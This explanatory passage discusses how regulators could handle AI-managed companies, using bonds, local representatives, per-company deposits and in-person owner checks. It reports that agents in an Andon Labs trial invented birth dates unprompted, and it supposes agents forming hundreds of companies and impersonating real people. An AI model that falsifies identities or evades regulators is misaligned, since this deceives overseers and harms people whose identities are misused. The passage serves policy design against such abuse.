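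Milei has replied to critics that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, because officials would have a named entity to pursue. This is true of companies that use the category, but a regulator in another country would still need the entity to have money or a person within its reach. Harari has warned that Argentina could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial capital of the Dutch East India Company. People ran that company, so his warning applies to distant companies that are accountable to nobody, whether or not AI manages them.

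A firm can move to another country more easily than it can move its customers, so a country can require foreign AI-managed firms to register, appoint a local representative and post a bond before local banks and payment processors may serve them. In the worked example, a bond of slightly more than $1 million would make the breach unprofitable even if the firm kept no other assets in the country. At an annual fee of 2%, the bond would cost an honest firm about $20,000 a year, which a small exporter might not be able to afford. A smaller bond with more frequent inspections would exclude fewer firms.

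### Mass formation and false identities

Investigators would also struggle to pursue, one at a time, the hundreds of companies that Knobel fears an agent could create. If forming each company costs $100 and closing it takes an investigator 20 hours, the agent's operator could form 300 companies for $30,000, and closing them would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work.

The companies would probably share something, such as a payment account, a signing key or a set of instructions. A court could let the regulator freeze every company that shares it and release any that prove they are independent. Requiring a refundable deposit for each company would make it harder to set up many of them, even before any breach occurs. At $5,000 per company, someone setting up 300 would have to tie up $1.5 million, while an honest founder with one company who could otherwise earn 5%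 on the money would lose $250 a year.

The deposit would not reveal who was behind the companies. Knobel wrote in August 2025 that AI could invent people or impersonate real ones with stolen information. He gives no figures for how often either happens. The invented birth dates in Andon Labs' December trial are evidence that some agents will falsify identity details without being told to, but they don't show that agents can pass identity checks at a bank or a company register. The European Union plans to publish guidelines by 2027 on how financial firms should check customers remotely.

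Even without better forgery detection, an enforcement agency could pick AI-managed firms at random and ask each named owner to appear in person at an office or embassy within 14 days. If the owner did not appear, the agency could block payments to them and, after a second notice, freeze the firm's account except for wages and refunds. A real owner who was ill or travelling would have time to explain.

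When a firm is registered under a stolen identity, the named owner may know nothing about the company and could be fined or sued for something an AI agent did. Before enforcing a penalty against a named owner, a regulator should have evidence that the person received money, held a password or took some other part in the firm.
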